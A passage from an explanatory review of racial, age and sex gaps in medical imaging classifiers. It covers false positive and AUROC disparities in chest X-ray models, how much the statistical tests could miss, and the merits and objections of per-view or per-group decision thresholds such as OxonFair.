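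When the researchers compared patients only within the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, 88 models still had a significant gap in false positive rates. Differences in age, or in who was too ill to stand for an X-ray, therefore do not fully explain the gaps.

They repeated the test on 299 more models, built on 22 encoders they had pretrained themselves and one with random parameters. Again, no racial gap in AUROC was significant at either hospital, but gaps in false positive rates were significant in 259 models in Boston and 140 at Stanford. The median gap within hospitals was 8.9 points for encoders pretrained on the ordinary data, 9.6 points for those pretrained on equal numbers from each racial group and 9.3 points for the random encoder. Balancing the encoder's data therefore did not reduce the gap. However, the last layer still learned from unbalanced data, so the experiment did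 not test the effect of balancing the data throughout training.

The researchers also re-examined nine published studies, using the reported results and group sizes. Only one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in true or false positive rates. One of the 36 was the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. In Boston, that gap was 12.2 points between groups defined by race and sex, while the chance gap was 3.6 points even after allowing for repeated images, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

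### How much the tests could have missed

Not finding AUROC gaps is weaker evidence than finding gaps in false positive rates. To be significant, an AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.08 in a typical Boston model and about 0.07 in a typical Stanford model, even before the correction for testing many models. Lotfinia and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a typical AUROC gap of 0.078, the test detected it only 64% of the time.

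When the researchers pooled patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. They point out that the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. But the median gap was almost the same in the pooled data (0.059) as in Boston alone (0.060), while the chance gap was smaller (0.035 compared with 0.046). Part of the explanation may therefore be that the larger pooled sample made real gaps easier to detect.

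The published studies have the same weakness. In one set of skin images, a model's AUROC differed by 0.15 between lighter and darker skin. The difference was not statistically significant because the smaller group had only 207 images, but a gap that large would matter if it were real. Another 20 of the 34 AUROC comparisons came from a single study of abdominal scans.

If different score levels fully explained the gaps, groups with lower false positive rates should also have lower true positive rates. The evidence is mixed. In Boston, the same racial group had the lowest rate of both kinds in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. At Stanford, this happened in 48 models, compared with 39 expected. But no racial gap in true positive rates was significant at either hospital, perhaps because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it.

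Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models ranked patients significantly better in some age groups than in others, as measured by AUROC, and no choice of thresholds can remove those gaps. AUROC gaps between the sexes were significant only in the Spanish collection, in eight of 54 models. Seven of those eight were models for detecting an enlarged heart.

All the models also used frozen encoders, so the result may not hold for networks trained end to end. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining, but they did not test whether changing them would help.

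### Changing thresholds before retraining

The reasons to adjust thresholds first are mainly practical. Adjusting them takes minutes, works on a finished model and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Retraining to reduce bias takes a lot of compute, and in the benchmarks it seldom beat standard training.

The threshold can depend on how an image was taken instead of on the patient's demographic group. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter set a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which is the direction the beam passed through the chest (front to back or back to front). If scores run higher in one view, and one racial group has a larger share of its X-rays taken in that view, a shared threshold will produce a racial gap. Lotfinia and colleagues give the results for Boston patients, with the gaps between racial groups in percentage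 points.

| Training data | True positive gap, one threshold | True positive gap, threshold per view | False positive gap, one threshold | False positive gap, threshold per view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.7 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Stanford | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The gap in detection narrowed by 45% and 28%, and the model needed no information about race. The gap in false alarms hardly changed for the Stanford model. This fits the finding that most models had unequal false positive rates even among patients with the same view. Lotter also tried augmentation, which widened the gap in detection by two points for both models.

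OxonFair, the toolkit by Delaney and colleagues, directly sets a threshold for each demographic group. It sorts each group's validation examples by score and counts the correct and incorrect predictions at every possible threshold. It then searches for the combination of thresholds that best meets the user's goal, such as the highest accuracy with a gap below five points. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of groups. On a laptop, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

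For deep networks, OxonFair can use the network's own estimate of a person's group. Delaney and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, using attributes linked to sex. They measured the gap as the difference in true positive rates between men and women.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 86.7% | 26.4 points |
| Adversarial training | 86.1% | 25.0 points |
| Separate output layers | 85.6% | 6.5 points |
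| OxonFair | 85.8% | 3.9 points |

A user can also require a minimum detection rate in every group, as Mittelstadt and colleagues propose. This avoids closing a gap by missing more cases. With a required rate of 90% for both sexes, accuracy was 81.8% with OxonFair and 77.6% with a plain network that used one lower threshold for everyone. The single threshold had to be low enough to reach 90% in the worse-served sex, so it produced unnecessary false alarms in the other.

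These photographs make it easy to estimate a person's sex, and the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Tweets were a harder case. Delaney and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the gap between men and women in detected hate speech below five points on validation data, but on test data the gap was between 2.1 and 8.5 points, depending on the goal. Knowing each person's recorded sex did not reliably help, so they mainly blame the small number of positive examples; thresholds chosen on few cases partly fit gaps that arose by chance.

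### Objections to group-specific thresholds

A hospital has to know or guess a patient's group to apply the right threshold. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) notes that healthcare data often lack race and ethnicity. Analysts can estimate them, for example from surnames and addresses, but errors in the estimates can seriously distort the measured gaps. Adjusting one shared threshold avoids this problem but achieves little. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a method that does this in early warning software. The method moved the threshold from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, with only modest effects. In the example above with ten patients in each group, any shared threshold that detects more illness in group 2 also causes more false alarms in group 1.

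Treating people differently by race or sex may also be unlawful in some uses. Delaney and colleagues describe their method as a form of positive discrimination and warn that it will often be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons. The same concern applies when the network infers the group. Some tools also use chance. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), which concerns treatment for opioid addiction, describes a method that can choose randomly between thresholds when fixed ones cannot satisfy the fairness condition exactly. Two patients from the same group with the same score could then receive different predictions.

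The difference in score levels may also be justified. Suppose the scores in the example were calibrated risks and group 2 was at lower risk. With thresholds of 0.5 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2, a patient in group 2 with a 35% risk would get a positive call, while a patient in group 1 with a 45% risk would not. Equalising the error rates would then mean treating the lower-risk patient first.

Changing the threshold also cannot improve how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. Suppose a model detects 80% of ill patients in both groups, but gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients in the first group and 30% in the second. Raising the second group's threshold would reduce its false alarms, but the model would miss more ill patients in that group. Equalising both rates would mean making predictions worse for the first group. Only a model that better separates ill from healthy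 patients in the second group would help that group without harming anyone.

Finally, thresholds that suit one hospital may not suit the next. Schrouff and colleagues' correction was an adjustment of this kind, and it widened the gap when they applied it to other units of the same hospital. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) derives limits on how large a gap can become in a new population, but using them requires a limit on how much the two populations differ. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proposes estimating the disease's prevalence in each group at the new site before choosing thresholds there. This addresses changes in prevalence, but not differences in scanners or in how the disease looks.

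It is safest to set thresholds on local patients, but with too few of them, chance can again distort the measured detection rates. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 ill patients from each group. In the Boston data, 3.4% of images show a collapsed lung. For a condition that rare, a hospital would need labelled scans of more than 7,000 patients per group.
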